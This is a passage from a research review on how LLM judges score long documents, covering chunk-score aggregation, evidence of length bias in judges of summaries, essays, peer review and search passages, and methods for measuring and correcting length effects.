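They identified the claims most at risk from splitting by comparing the share of a claim's word pairs found anywhere in the document with the share found in the best single chunk. A difference means the claim's wording comes from more than one chunk. For these claims, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on eight of 11 datasets. The reverse change stayed below 5%. Taking the maximum score over more chunks creates more chances to wrongly judge a claim as supported, but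 in this test, separating connected evidence had a larger effect.

The same problem may explain why the maximum did badly on DiverseSumm, where each summary draws on ten news articles that partly conflict. No single article supports the sentence "Reports disagree about the number of injured." GPT-4o reached 57.4% on DiverseSumm with the full text and 53.0% with the maximum.

None of the three rules can fix this for a whole-document criterion. When a document is within the judge's reliable length, the near-tie is a reason to try scoring the full text first, since that keeps the connections between passages and costs less. For longer documents, the maximum chunk score is still the better supported choice for an "any" criterion, provided the judge rarely gives false positives.

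### Harmful text and attitudes to AI

No published study appears to compare the mean, minimum and maximum chunk scores with human labels of whole documents for a harm or alignment criterion, though several come close in some respects.

*A Bootstrapped Model to Detect Abuse and Intent in White Supremacist Corpora* (2020) looks for texts that combine abuse with an intention to act. Because the two may appear in neighbouring segments, it multiplies the highest abuse score by the highest intent score within each group of three adjacent segments. The document's score is the highest of these products. If one segment scores 0.9 for abuse and 0.1 for intent, and the next scores 0.1 and 0.8, their separate products are below 0.1, but together they give 0.72. Restricting the search to neighbours prevents a long text from scoring high because of an insult on page 1 and an unrelated plan on page 50.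 The design is sensible, but the paper describes it as a choice and doesn't compare it with simpler rules.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) scored whole documents with Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer. It also split them into chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters and averaged the chunk scores. It concludes that for documents over 20,000 characters, the averaged chunk scores can't replace the whole-document score. The two methods give different results, but without human labels we can't tell which is right.

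Kramár and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested several rules for combining scores, but their long prompts were artificial, so nobody had to judge a real document as a whole.

The results from summaries may also overstate how well the maximum would work for harmful text. Most sentences in a typical summary have support somewhere in the source, so the result is still correct if the judge also mistakenly finds support in another chunk. In a large collection of web pages, most documents contain no harmful passage, and a mistaken yes on any chunk wrongly flags the whole document. The maximum still suits the question of whether any passage is harmful, but the judge needs a much lower rate of false alarms for it to work well.

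## Do judges score longer documents higher or lower than they should?

A long document may deserve a different score from a short one. A 400-page chemistry handbook is more likely than a leaflet to contain a dangerous recipe, so a judge that looks for dangerous recipes should flag a larger share of handbooks. That difference comes from the content the judge is meant to detect, so it isn't a length confound.

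### Three routes from length to score

Length can affect a score through the document's content, the judge's bias or the scoring procedure. Longer documents usually contain more material, some of which may be relevant to the criterion. A judge may also be biased toward long documents because they look thorough, or against them because they look padded, even when the content is the same. The procedure can also affect scores differently by length, for example when truncation hides more of a long document or when taking the maximum chunk score gives it more chances of a false alarm.

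Only the content should affect the score. A raw correlation between score and length mixes all three effects, so it can't show by itself whether the judge is biased by length. Even a perfect judge's scores can correlate with length, as with the handbooks. The correlation can also be near zero even when the judge makes large errors, for example when longer documents contain more offending material but the judge reads only excerpts of a fixed size.

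In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. This raw association could reflect a preference for length, but a few extra words can also add a fact that the shorter summary lacks.

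*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations with two kinds of pairs. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. In the others, the longer answer is more complete. A judge that favours length itself would prefer the longer answer in both cases. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer when the extra text was padding (−0.12, where 0 means no preference) and identified the more complete answer 96% of the time. So at least one judge distinguished padding from content in short answers.

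### Wordiness and coverage

Search engine researchers faced the problem of scoring documents of different lengths long before LLM judges existed. In *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, Robertson and Walker (1994) described two reasons why a document might be long. Their "verbosity hypothesis" is that it covers the same material as a short document in more words. Their "scope hypothesis" is that it covers more material, and in the extreme case consists of several unrelated short documents joined together. They expected real collections to contain a mixture of the two, and noticed that some long news items read like short ones strung together.

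The right treatment of length depends on which explanation is true. Robertson and Walker mostly assumed wordiness. One of their formulas gives a document credit for a search term according to

*tf* / (*k* · *d*/Δ + *tf*)

Here *tf* is the number of times the term occurs, *d* is the document's length, Δ is the average length in the collection, and *k* is a constant of about 1 to 2. The result is multiplied by a weight for how informative the term is.

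With *k* = 1, a document of average length that contains the term four times scores 4/5, or 0.80. A document twice as long with eight occurrences scores 8/10, which is also 0.80, so repeating everything doesn't raise the score. But a document twice as long with only four occurrences scores 4/6, or 0.67. That is unfair if its first half is identical to the shorter document and its second half is about something else, because it still contains all the useful material.

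For documents that are long because they cover more material, Robertson and Walker suggest finding suitable boundaries and treating short passages as the units to retrieve. This is the same idea as scoring chunks separately.

The distinction between coverage and wordiness also helps decide what score a long document deserves. A report that covers five technical subjects may well be more likely to contain instructions for a weapon, while one that repeats a harmless argument five times is not. Neither kind of length should matter for a criterion that averages over the whole document, such as "is mostly hostile to AI". If a criterion rewards completeness, extra coverage should raise the score but extra words alone should not.

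Incomplete labels can give a false picture of how a document's length relates to its relevance or harmfulness. Several studies had found that longer documents were more often relevant to a search, as the scope hypothesis predicts. According to *Revisiting the Relationship between Document Length and Relevance*, that finding was an artefact of treating the test collections as complete when human assessors had not judged every document. Similarly, if reviewers looking for harmful text label only the documents that a filter has flagged, and the filter flags long documents more readily, they will find more harmful long documents than harmful short ones, even if both are equally common.

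### Evidence that judges favour long texts

In *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models as reviewers of 240 scientific papers from 17 fields, which human experts had also reviewed. The models' average scores rose with the length of the paper, whether they received the text or images of the pages. In several length ranges, this rise did not match the human reviewers' scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that models overvalue longer inputs regardless of quality.

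They plot this trend but don't give its size, and they don't compare papers of similar quality. They also removed the reference list from each paper before DeepSeek-V3 scored it, a test that could have shown a direct effect of length. The average error of the overall score fell from 3.74 to 3.70 points when the model reasoned step by step, but rose from 3.26 to 3.37 when it gave the score directly. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they are not evidence that the reference lists had inflated the scores.

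A much larger study points slightly the other way. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared four models' scores with human reviewers' scores on 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. For each paper, they subtracted the average human score from the model's score. They compared this difference between the third of papers with the longest main text and the third with the shortest, adjusting for field, authors and a prediction of the human score based on the paper's text.

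Relative to human scores, the models' scores were, if anything, slightly lower for the long papers, by 0.06 to 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash.

The adjustment may be imperfect, though. In the same analysis, the models scored papers with long titles 0.74 to 0.91 points higher, relative to human reviewers, than papers with short titles. Long titles are probably common in kinds of papers that models overrate, and the adjustment did not fully remove that difference, since a few extra words in a title are unlikely to have such a large effect. An effect of 0.1 points for the length of the main text could have a similar cause. ICLR also limits the length of the main text, so its papers vary less in length than a collection of web documents would.

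Comparing shorter and longer versions of the same text helps separate the effect of length from other differences between documents. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, using passages from two search test collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a shorter and a longer version of each passage, and the researchers kept only versions that passed a separate check, also by Gemini, that the meaning was preserved. Four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then rated, from 0 to 3, how relevant each version was to a query.

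All four models gave lower labels when passages were shortened. Lengthening passages raised labels that had started low, but could lower those of highly relevant passages. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a clear tendency to disfavour short passages.

The results for shortening are better evidence than those for lengthening. Because labels can't go below 0 or above 3, even random changes would raise low labels and lower high ones. The researchers also chose passages by the judge's first label. Some of those labels were probably flukes, which a second rating would tend to correct. The study's rewrites into active and passive voice largely preserve length, so they are a useful baseline for how much labels change after any rewriting.

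Shortening lowered labels throughout, which random changes can't easily explain. But a summary can keep a passage's main meaning and still lose the detail that answers the query, and then a lower label is correct.

The effect was small for a stronger judge. Mohtadi and colleagues compared judges' labels for full texts and summaries, using the same scale. Going by the share of each label, GPT-4o's average was only 0.03 to 0.05 points lower with the 80-token summaries. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell in some cases and rose in others.

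Length could also raise scores indirectly, through keyword matches. When Yu and colleagues inserted the words of the query at the start of an irrelevant passage, Gemma-3-4B usually gave the passage the highest label, though Mistral and Qwen were more robust. A long document is more likely to contain the words of a criterion somewhere, so a judge that reacts to such words will tend to overrate it.

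### Evidence from student essays

Two studies of student essays suggest that LLM judges are biased against length. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a dataset of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. The models received the official rubric and one essay at a time.

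Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length. For the models, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, with a median of 0.42. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays (at most 234 words) 0.52 points higher than humans did, and the longest fifth (at least 478 words) 0.78 points lower.

The largest errors followed the same pattern. On each of 36 essays, at least two thirds of the models missed the human score by two or more points. The 24 essays they scored too low had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 they scored too high had a median of 236.

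*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) used ASAP 2.0 and two collections of essays by English learners. Its strongest judge was Llama-3.1-70B.

| Collection | Average length in words | Human scores | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 363 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 329 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 428 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

*Correlation between an essay's score and its number of words.*

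On ASAP 2.0, the result is close to that of Rangel and Davalos, but both studies used the same collection, so they don't show that judges generally give length less weight than people do. On DREsS, the judge's scores and the human raters' scores were about equally related to length. On ELLIPSE, which has separate scores for cohesion, grammar, vocabulary and other aspects of language, the judge's scores were more closely related to length than the human raters' scores were.

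### An inaccurate judge can look biased against length

A judge's scores can correlate less with length than human scores do, even if the judge doesn't mark long essays down. Suppose length has no direct effect on the judge's scores, and they rise with length only because they partly agree with the human scores, which were higher for longer essays. If the relationships are roughly linear, the judge's correlation with length will be its correlation with the human scores multiplied by the human scores' correlation with length.

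In the study by Rangel and Davalos, the median correlation between model and human scores was 0.53, and the correlation between human scores and essay length was 0.73. If model scores were related to length only through their agreement with human scores, their correlation with length would be about 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39. The actual figure was 0.42, so the typical model gave long essays about the same scores as short essays that humans had rated equally.

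The errors at both ends of the length range have a similar explanation. The models used a narrower range of scores than the human raters, with 97% of model scores between 2 and 4, compared with 85% of human scores. Essays that human raters gave a 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and those given a 1 averaged 2.15. For the median model, the spread of scores was 0.62 times the human spread, and the correlation with human scores was 0.53. An essay that human raters scored one point higher therefore got only about a third of a point more from the model, on average (0.53 × 0.62 = 0.33).

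The average human score rose 2.19 points, from 1.88 in the shortest fifth of essays to 4.07 in the longest. A judge unaffected by length would therefore have raised its scores by about 0.7 points, and the median model raised them by about 0.9. Such a judge would have overrated the short essays and underrated the long ones about as much as the median model did, because most short essays were weak, most long ones were strong, and the judge gave nearly all of them middling scores.

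The same calculation also changes the interpretation of the other two collections. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the scores of a judge that ignored length could not correlate more strongly with length than the human scores did. On ELLIPSE, that limit is 0.18, but Kucia and colleagues measured 0.33 for Llama. Random errors in the human scores could hide part of the true relationship with length, but they would have to be very large to explain this gap. Llama therefore probably gave longer essays higher marks than shorter essays with the same human scores. The evidence from DREsS is weaker, because Llama's correlation of 0.39 is only just above the limit of 0.37.

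These estimates are rough and combine medians and averages from published results. Still, they suggest that the essay studies are compatible with a mild bias toward long texts and give little reason to think that judges are biased against them.

A judge can also be too generous or too strict regardless of a document's length. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and two open models gave 7.9. Adding the same 2.5 points to every paper would affect long and short papers equally. But GPT-5's scores were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.0 compared with 1.9 for the human reviewers. When a judge compresses the scale like this, its errors will vary with length whenever true quality does.

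### The human scores may be wrong too

All these comparisons treat human scores as correct, but people may reward length for its own sake. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, examined 2,389 essays that students in Germany and Switzerland wrote in 30 minutes for an English test. The students' command of English and background factors such as gender and general cognitive ability together explained 38% of the variation in trained raters' scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%.

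That is a large increase, but it doesn't prove that the raters were biased. The researchers measured command of English through grades, reading, listening and the students' confidence in their own writing. These measures leave out some of what makes an essay good. A student also needs space to develop an argument, and in a timed test, writing more can be a sign of fluency.

In a second experiment, 84 trainee teachers rated short, medium and long essays that the trained raters had scored equally. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. This could mean that the trainees were biased against long essays, or that the trained raters had given extra credit for length. If the trained raters had done so, the long essays were worse in other respects than short ones with the same score, and an unbiased reader would rate them lower. Fleckenstein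 and colleagues think it more plausible that the trained raters were at least partly right to reward length.

In the ASAP 2.0 essays, a formula using only word count, fitted to 100 scored essays, agreed with the human raters better than any of the 18 open-weight LLMs did. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models that give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes. If so, part of the apparent error in the model scores is error in the human scores. The models would then also share some of the raters' preference for longer essays, since they gave about the same marks to long and short essays with equal human scores.

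### Why the direction can change

The effect of length also depends on the task. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that a good argumentative essay needs a certain length, while a good email is short. Even within ASAP 2.0, the correlation between human scores and length ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across seven essay topics, and the models agreed best with the human raters on topics where the human scores depended least on length. A preference for longer texts measured on one kind of text may therefore not apply to another.

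The essays and search passages are also far shorter than the documents that judges have trouble scoring. The median essay in the full ASAP 2.0 collection has 345 words, or somewhat under 500 tokens, which is within the range where judges usually work well. These experiments can therefore show a judge's preferences, but not how it scores documents that are too long for it to handle well.

Scientific papers are long enough for both effects to matter. A judge that overlooks more flaws in a long paper will score it too high, even if it doesn't favor length itself. Domhan and Zhu's judges, for example, listed fewer translation errors when they received the same text in larger pieces. Missed flaws could explain some of the trend that Gao and colleagues found, but their data can't distinguish this from a preference for long papers.

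A severity score, by contrast, falls when the judge misses the offending passage, from about 8 to about 2 in the invented report. Missed passages can therefore make a long document's quality score too high and its harm score too low. A bias toward thorough-looking text could raise the quality score further, but there is no obvious reason for it to change the harm score. None of these studies of length used a criterion about harm or attitudes to AI, so a separate test is needed to find even the direction of the effect for such a criterion.

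## How can a length effect be measured and corrected?

To find out how much of a length effect comes from the judge and the scoring procedure, one can either change a document's length without changing its relevant content or compare the judge's scores with human scores for real documents of different lengths.

### Tests that change the document

A judge may give the same document a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next, so it helps to first score some unchanged documents several times to see how much the scores vary. With that much variation, a half-point change in one document means little, but an average change of half a point across 100 documents could be clear evidence of a length effect.

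The simplest test is to add neutral text to the document and score it again. The added text should come from similar documents that people have checked and found clean. Under a presence criterion, the score should stay the same, and any drop is dilution. Under an average criterion, the score should move by a predictable amount. If 5,000 tokens that deserve an 8 are joined to 5,000 that deserve a 2, the correct score is 5, and only a departure from 5 is a length effect.

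One can also test for a length effect by repeating the document's own text. *A Polya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) formally requires that a search engine give a document the same score when it is joined to copies of itself. An LLM judge's score should also stay the same under a presence or average criterion, though a judge of writing quality can reasonably mark repetition down. Hu, Song and colleagues tried this with answers written by GPT-4 in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). When an answer consisted of the same text three times over, GPT-4 as judge preferred it to the baseline answer less than half the time, so it didn't reward length alone.

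Adding text also changes where the decisive passage sits. To separate dilution from position effects, one can repeat the earlier test of moving a passage to different depths, this time in clean documents of several lengths, and also score the same documents without it. The results might look like this:

| Document length | Passage at the start | In the middle | At the end | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
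| 2,000 tokens | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 tokens | 7.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

*Invented average scores for severity.*

The average score for documents containing the passage falls from 8.0 to 6.5 as documents get longer, a length effect of 1.5 points. Within the longer documents, scores for the best and worst positions differ by 2.5 points. The last column shows whether scores for clean documents also change with length, which could affect the rate of false alarms. A planted passage may stand out, so real passages could be harder to find than this test suggests.

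Shuffling a document's sections keeps its length and content the same, so a change in the score must come from the order. This works best when the sections are independent, like the entries in an encyclopedia. Shuffling the chapters of a novel also disrupts the plot, which may itself change the score.

An evaluator can measure what truncation loses by scoring the same document at increasing cut-offs, such as its first 512, 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 tokens. An accurate judge would give the invented report about 2 at cut-offs before token 9,300, where the offending passage ends, and about 8 at later ones. Under a presence criterion, the correct score cannot fall as the judge receives more text. If the average score is lower at 20,000 tokens than at 10,000, the judge is missing passages it found in the shorter text.

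The last test compares whole-document scores with combined chunk scores on texts short enough for the judge to handle reliably. Suppose a clean 2,000-token text scores 2 as a whole, but the highest score among its four 500-token chunks averages 3. Since the judge can handle the full text, the extra point comes from splitting and taking the maximum. Four independent draws from the chunk scores used earlier would produce almost exactly this increase. On long documents, the same comparison would mix this effect with the judge's difficulty with length.

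For judges that compare two texts, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simpler measure. It takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the right choice and subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A judge with 80% accuracy on the first kind of pair and 60% on the second has a length bias of 20 points. The measure assumes that both kinds of pair are equally difficult.

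### Comparing the judge with human scores

To test whether a judge favours length in real documents, one can have people score a sample of them, subtract each human score from the judge's score, and check whether the difference grows with length. Tests with altered documents can't show this.

Kishore (2026) demonstrates this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory, a method for working out how much scores depend on the choice of prompt, model and run. The data are simulated and represent 120 short requests by learners of English, scored from 0 to 5 by three human raters and by three language models with four prompts each. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the models' scores to see which checks would detect it.

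The usual checks did not reveal the length bias. The combined model scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, and their averages were almost identical. But the regression found that the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores for each standard deviation of length (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.32). One standard deviation was 9.5 words, so ten extra words added about a quarter of a point. Because the data are simulated, this result doesn't show how strongly real judges reward length, but it does show that scores can agree closely with human ratings and still have a length bias.

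In a smaller example with invented numbers, a judge and several human raters score 100 documents from 0 to 10 for hostility to AI. The documents are split into four length bins of 25, and those in each bin are four times as long as those in the bin before.

| Length in tokens | Step | Human average | Judge average | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
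| 16,000 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 64,000 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

Using steps instead of raw token counts keeps the longest documents from dominating the result. The average step is 1.5 and the average difference is 0.6. To get the slope, multiply each bin's distance from the average step by its distance from the average difference, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared step distances:

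[(−1.5)(−0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.2) + (0.5)(0.2) + (1.5)(0.5)] / (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) = 1.7 / 5 = 0.34

Each time document length quadruples, the judge's score rises by about a third of a point more than the human score. If the differences within each bin have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The judge's scores rise by 0.62 points per step, and the human scores by 0.28. Longer documents in this sample really were somewhat more hostile, so regressing the judge's scores on length alone would have overstated the bias by almost a factor of two.

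### When the two scales differ

The regression assumes that one point represents the same difference in quality for the judge as for the human raters. As seen with the student essays, a judge that gives nearly every text a middling score will seem to mark long texts down whenever long texts are better. Kishore recommends also including the human score in the regression, which tests whether the judge favours the longer of two documents that people scored equally.

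Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, allow for different scales in another way. Their model treats the judge's underlying score as

judge = *β* · human + *γ* · length + other features

where *β* stretches or compresses the human scale and *γ* is the judge's extra preference for length. They applied it to six judges and two collections of chatbot answers. The length coefficient was negative every time, and they conclude that the judges favour brevity relative to people.

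That conclusion may be wrong. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the coefficients by predicting human ratings from the judge's scores and from length. If people tend to prefer longer answers and the judge is imprecise but indifferent to length, then length still helps to predict the human ratings, because it carries information about quality that the judge missed, and *γ* comes out negative.

Kishore's adjustment has the opposite weakness. If the human scores are imprecise and longer texts tend to be better, length will partly act as a proxy for quality the raters missed, and the judge will seem to favour length. Running the regression both ways is therefore useful, because the true effect should lie between the two results if the relationships are roughly linear and people don't reward length for its own sake. More human raters per document would narrow the gap.

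### Length as a covariate

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise their model's win rate by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore predicted the judge's choices with a regression that has separate terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length:

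P(win) = logistic[model + *φ* · tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction]

The tanh function flattens out, so an extra hundred words matters less when the answer is already much longer than the baseline's. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the formula gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when the model was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The win rate's correlation with rankings by Chatbot Arena users rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a gain of this size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

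The correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut all of them to a few characters except the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the poor results to shortness. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Something similar could happen by accident in a document collection if many of the short documents are broken fragments that deserve their low scores.

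Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, use a linear version for scores of single texts. They were testing MARKERGEN, a method for making models write to a required length, and wanted to compare text quality fairly:

score = *β*₀ + *β*(method) + *β*(model) + *β*ₗ · length + error

They then remove the length term. This formula uses no human scores, so *β*ₗ includes any real connection between length and quality among texts by the same method and model. The formula also assumes that every extra word has the same effect.

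Whether a document counts as long depends on its genre, since 3,000 tokens is long for a news article but short for a contract. *Play Favorites* (2025) measures each answer's length relative to other answers to the same prompt and fits a separate length term for each judge. The same method could be applied to documents by measuring each one's length relative to others in its genre.

### Comparing texts of similar length

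Another option is to compare documents only with others in the same length band, which requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect. Hu and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval by preparing baseline answers in five bands of 200 words each and matching each evaluated answer with a baseline from its own band.

They also checked the results against human choices. The table shows how often people and the GPT-4 judge preferred answers that GPT-4 wrote under three prompts.

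| Prompt for the answer | Human | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human, same band | Judge, same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

*Win rates in percent, from Hu and colleagues.*

In all three rows, the length-controlled win rate was further from the human win rate than the raw win rate was. People preferred the detailed answers, and the correction removed much of that preference. However, Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what would happen at equal length, not which answer people prefer as written. The test is also hard for a regression because the prompts changed length and content together.

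Within the same length band, the judge and the human raters differed by only about a point. But each band needs enough documents, and comparisons within bands can't establish whether long documents as a group deserve higher scores than short ones. Dubois and colleagues tried a cruder version with two groups, answers longer and shorter than the baseline, and truncating bad answers raised the resulting win rate by 40.8 points.

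### Calibration on a labelled sample

With human scores for a sample of documents, one can learn a formula that converts the judge's score and the document's length into an estimate of the human score. Rangel and Davalos did this for student essays. In one of their runs, the formula was

−6.91 + 0.57 · (average score of three judges) + 1.39 · log(words)

with cut-offs that turn the result into a score from 1 to 6. If all three judges give an essay a 3, the formula turns this into a 4 for an essay of 610 words and a 2 for one of 234 words.

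Here the correction rewards length, because the human raters had given longer essays higher scores. With 100 labelled essays, agreement with the human raters (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.621 when the formula used only the judges' scores and 0.758 when it also used length. Even 25 labelled essays were enough for 0.716. Rangel and Davalos still advise against using length for consequential decisions, because the formula reproduces the raters' habits as well as their knowledge.

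The formula may also fail on new material. When they fitted it on six essay topics and tested it on the seventh, agreement averaged 0.74, but on the topic with the longest essays, including length made the result worse than the best judge's uncorrected scores. The length effect that Kucia and colleagues measured also differed between essay collections, so a correction learned on one could worsen scores on another. The labelled sample should therefore come from the same kind of documents as those being scored and cover every length range.

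It may be best to convert the judge's scores to the human scale before correcting for length. Maia Polo and colleagues got most of their improvement from this conversion, which used no information about length.

### Matching selection to relevance

A correction from search engine research compares how often a system retrieves documents of each length with how often documents of that length are relevant. Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996), in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*, sorted 741,856 documents by length and divided them into bins of 1,000. For 50 queries, they calculated each bin's share of the relevant documents and its share of the retrieved documents. In a fair system, the two shares would be similar across bins, but their system retrieved short documents too often and long ones too rarely.

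The search engine divided each document's score by a factor that grew with length. Singhal and colleagues replaced this factor with

(1 − slope) · pivot + slope · old factor

The pivot is the point where the two curves cross, and documents there keep their scores. With a pivot of 10 and a slope of 0.7, a long document's factor falls from 20 to 17, which raises its score by 18%. A short document's factor rises from 5 to 6.5, which lowers its score by 23%.

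The best slope improved average precision, a measure of ranking quality, by 11.7%, and a slope learned on other queries did almost as well. But the new formula strongly favoured the very longest documents. Replacing the old factor with a count of the different words in a document fixed this and brought the total improvement to 18.3%. So a correction can work well for most documents but fail for those of extreme length, which are often the ones that matter most when scoring long texts.

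The same comparison works for a filter based on an LLM judge. Suppose people read a random sample from each length bin and find hateful passages in 2% of the shortest documents and 15% of the longest, while the filter flags 3% and 40%. The filter should then flag 15% of the longest documents, not the 3% it flags among the shortest. A stricter threshold for flagging documents with more chunks would bring it closer to that target. But a filter could flag 15% of the longest documents and still choose the wrong ones, so one also has to count misses and false alarms in each bin.

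A textbook page, *Pivoted normalized document length*, notes that this method isn't always appropriate, for example in a collection of answers to frequently asked questions, where relevance may have little to do with length. *Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval* (2015) describes a method that corrects for wordiness and breadth of coverage in separate steps.

### When correction does harm

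If longer texts contain more of what the criterion measures, removing the whole effect of length also removes real differences between texts. In the example with four bins, subtracting the excess slope of 0.34 per step gives judge averages of 3.1, 3.3, 3.7 and 3.9, all within about 0.1 of the human averages. Subtracting the judge's full slope of 0.62 gives 3.1, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.0. These scores look free of length bias, but the longest documents score almost 0.8 points below their human average.

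The slope of a length correction, meaning how many points it takes off per extra character, can decide which model scores higher. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, has a correction that subtracts a fixed amount for every character over 2,000 and adds the same amount for every character under. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to the test's harder version, where KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and those of GPT-5.6-sol about 1,700. After the correction, KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6-sol 41. Reversing the correction using these average lengths puts KMed-31B about 3 points ahead.

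Similarly, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points, or 4.6 after correction for its longer answers. The correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful medical detail, so the 5.4 points it removed could have come from either. *MDIA* (2026) tested a system on 525 HealthBench questions. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 out of 1 because they left out required content, while those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, so at least some of the longer answers' advantage was deserved.

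In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), a judge rated AI-written peer reviews 0.65 points higher than human ones, and adding length to the regression shrank the gap by about 74%. This could mean that the judge scored longer reviews higher for their length alone, or that the AI reviews were longer because they contained more analysis.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates its length slope from answers written at different levels of verbosity, and sets the slope to zero if it is negative. This prevents the correction from rewarding long answers, but the method then can't correct a judge that is biased against them.

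No correction of this kind can recover a passage that the judge missed. The only remedy is to change what the judge receives. Suppose 10% of the documents as long as the invented report contain an offending passage, and the judge misses every one, giving these documents a 2, the same as clean documents, instead of an 8. The average score is then 0.6 points too low. Adding 0.6 to the score of every document of that length fixes the average, but clean and offending documents all score 2.6, so the filter still can't distinguish them.

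### What to report

Readers can only check for a length effect if they know how the scores came about. For a pipeline that scores documents in chunks, the description could look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | first 64,000 tokens; 1.2% of documents are longer |
| Chunk size and overlap | 2,000 tokens, no overlap |
| Aggregation rule | highest chunk score; flagged at 6 or more |
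| Number of chunks | median 1, 95th percentile 9, maximum 32 |
| Scores by length band | number of documents, average score and share flagged in each band |

If the pipeline uses student classifiers, the table should list the truncation cut-off for both the judge and the student, since they may have received different parts of the same document. If people have labelled a sample, the table should also give the false alarms and misses for each length band. Rangel and Davalos also recommend reporting how well length alone predicts the human scores, to show how much the judge adds beyond length.

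Kishore's checklist includes the exact prompts, the model versions, the number of runs, and the rate of unusable outputs. That rate should also be broken down by length, because models are more likely to return malformed answers when given long inputs. A pipeline that drops these answers without reporting them will lose mostly long documents, and the documents that still have scores will be shorter on average than the original collection.
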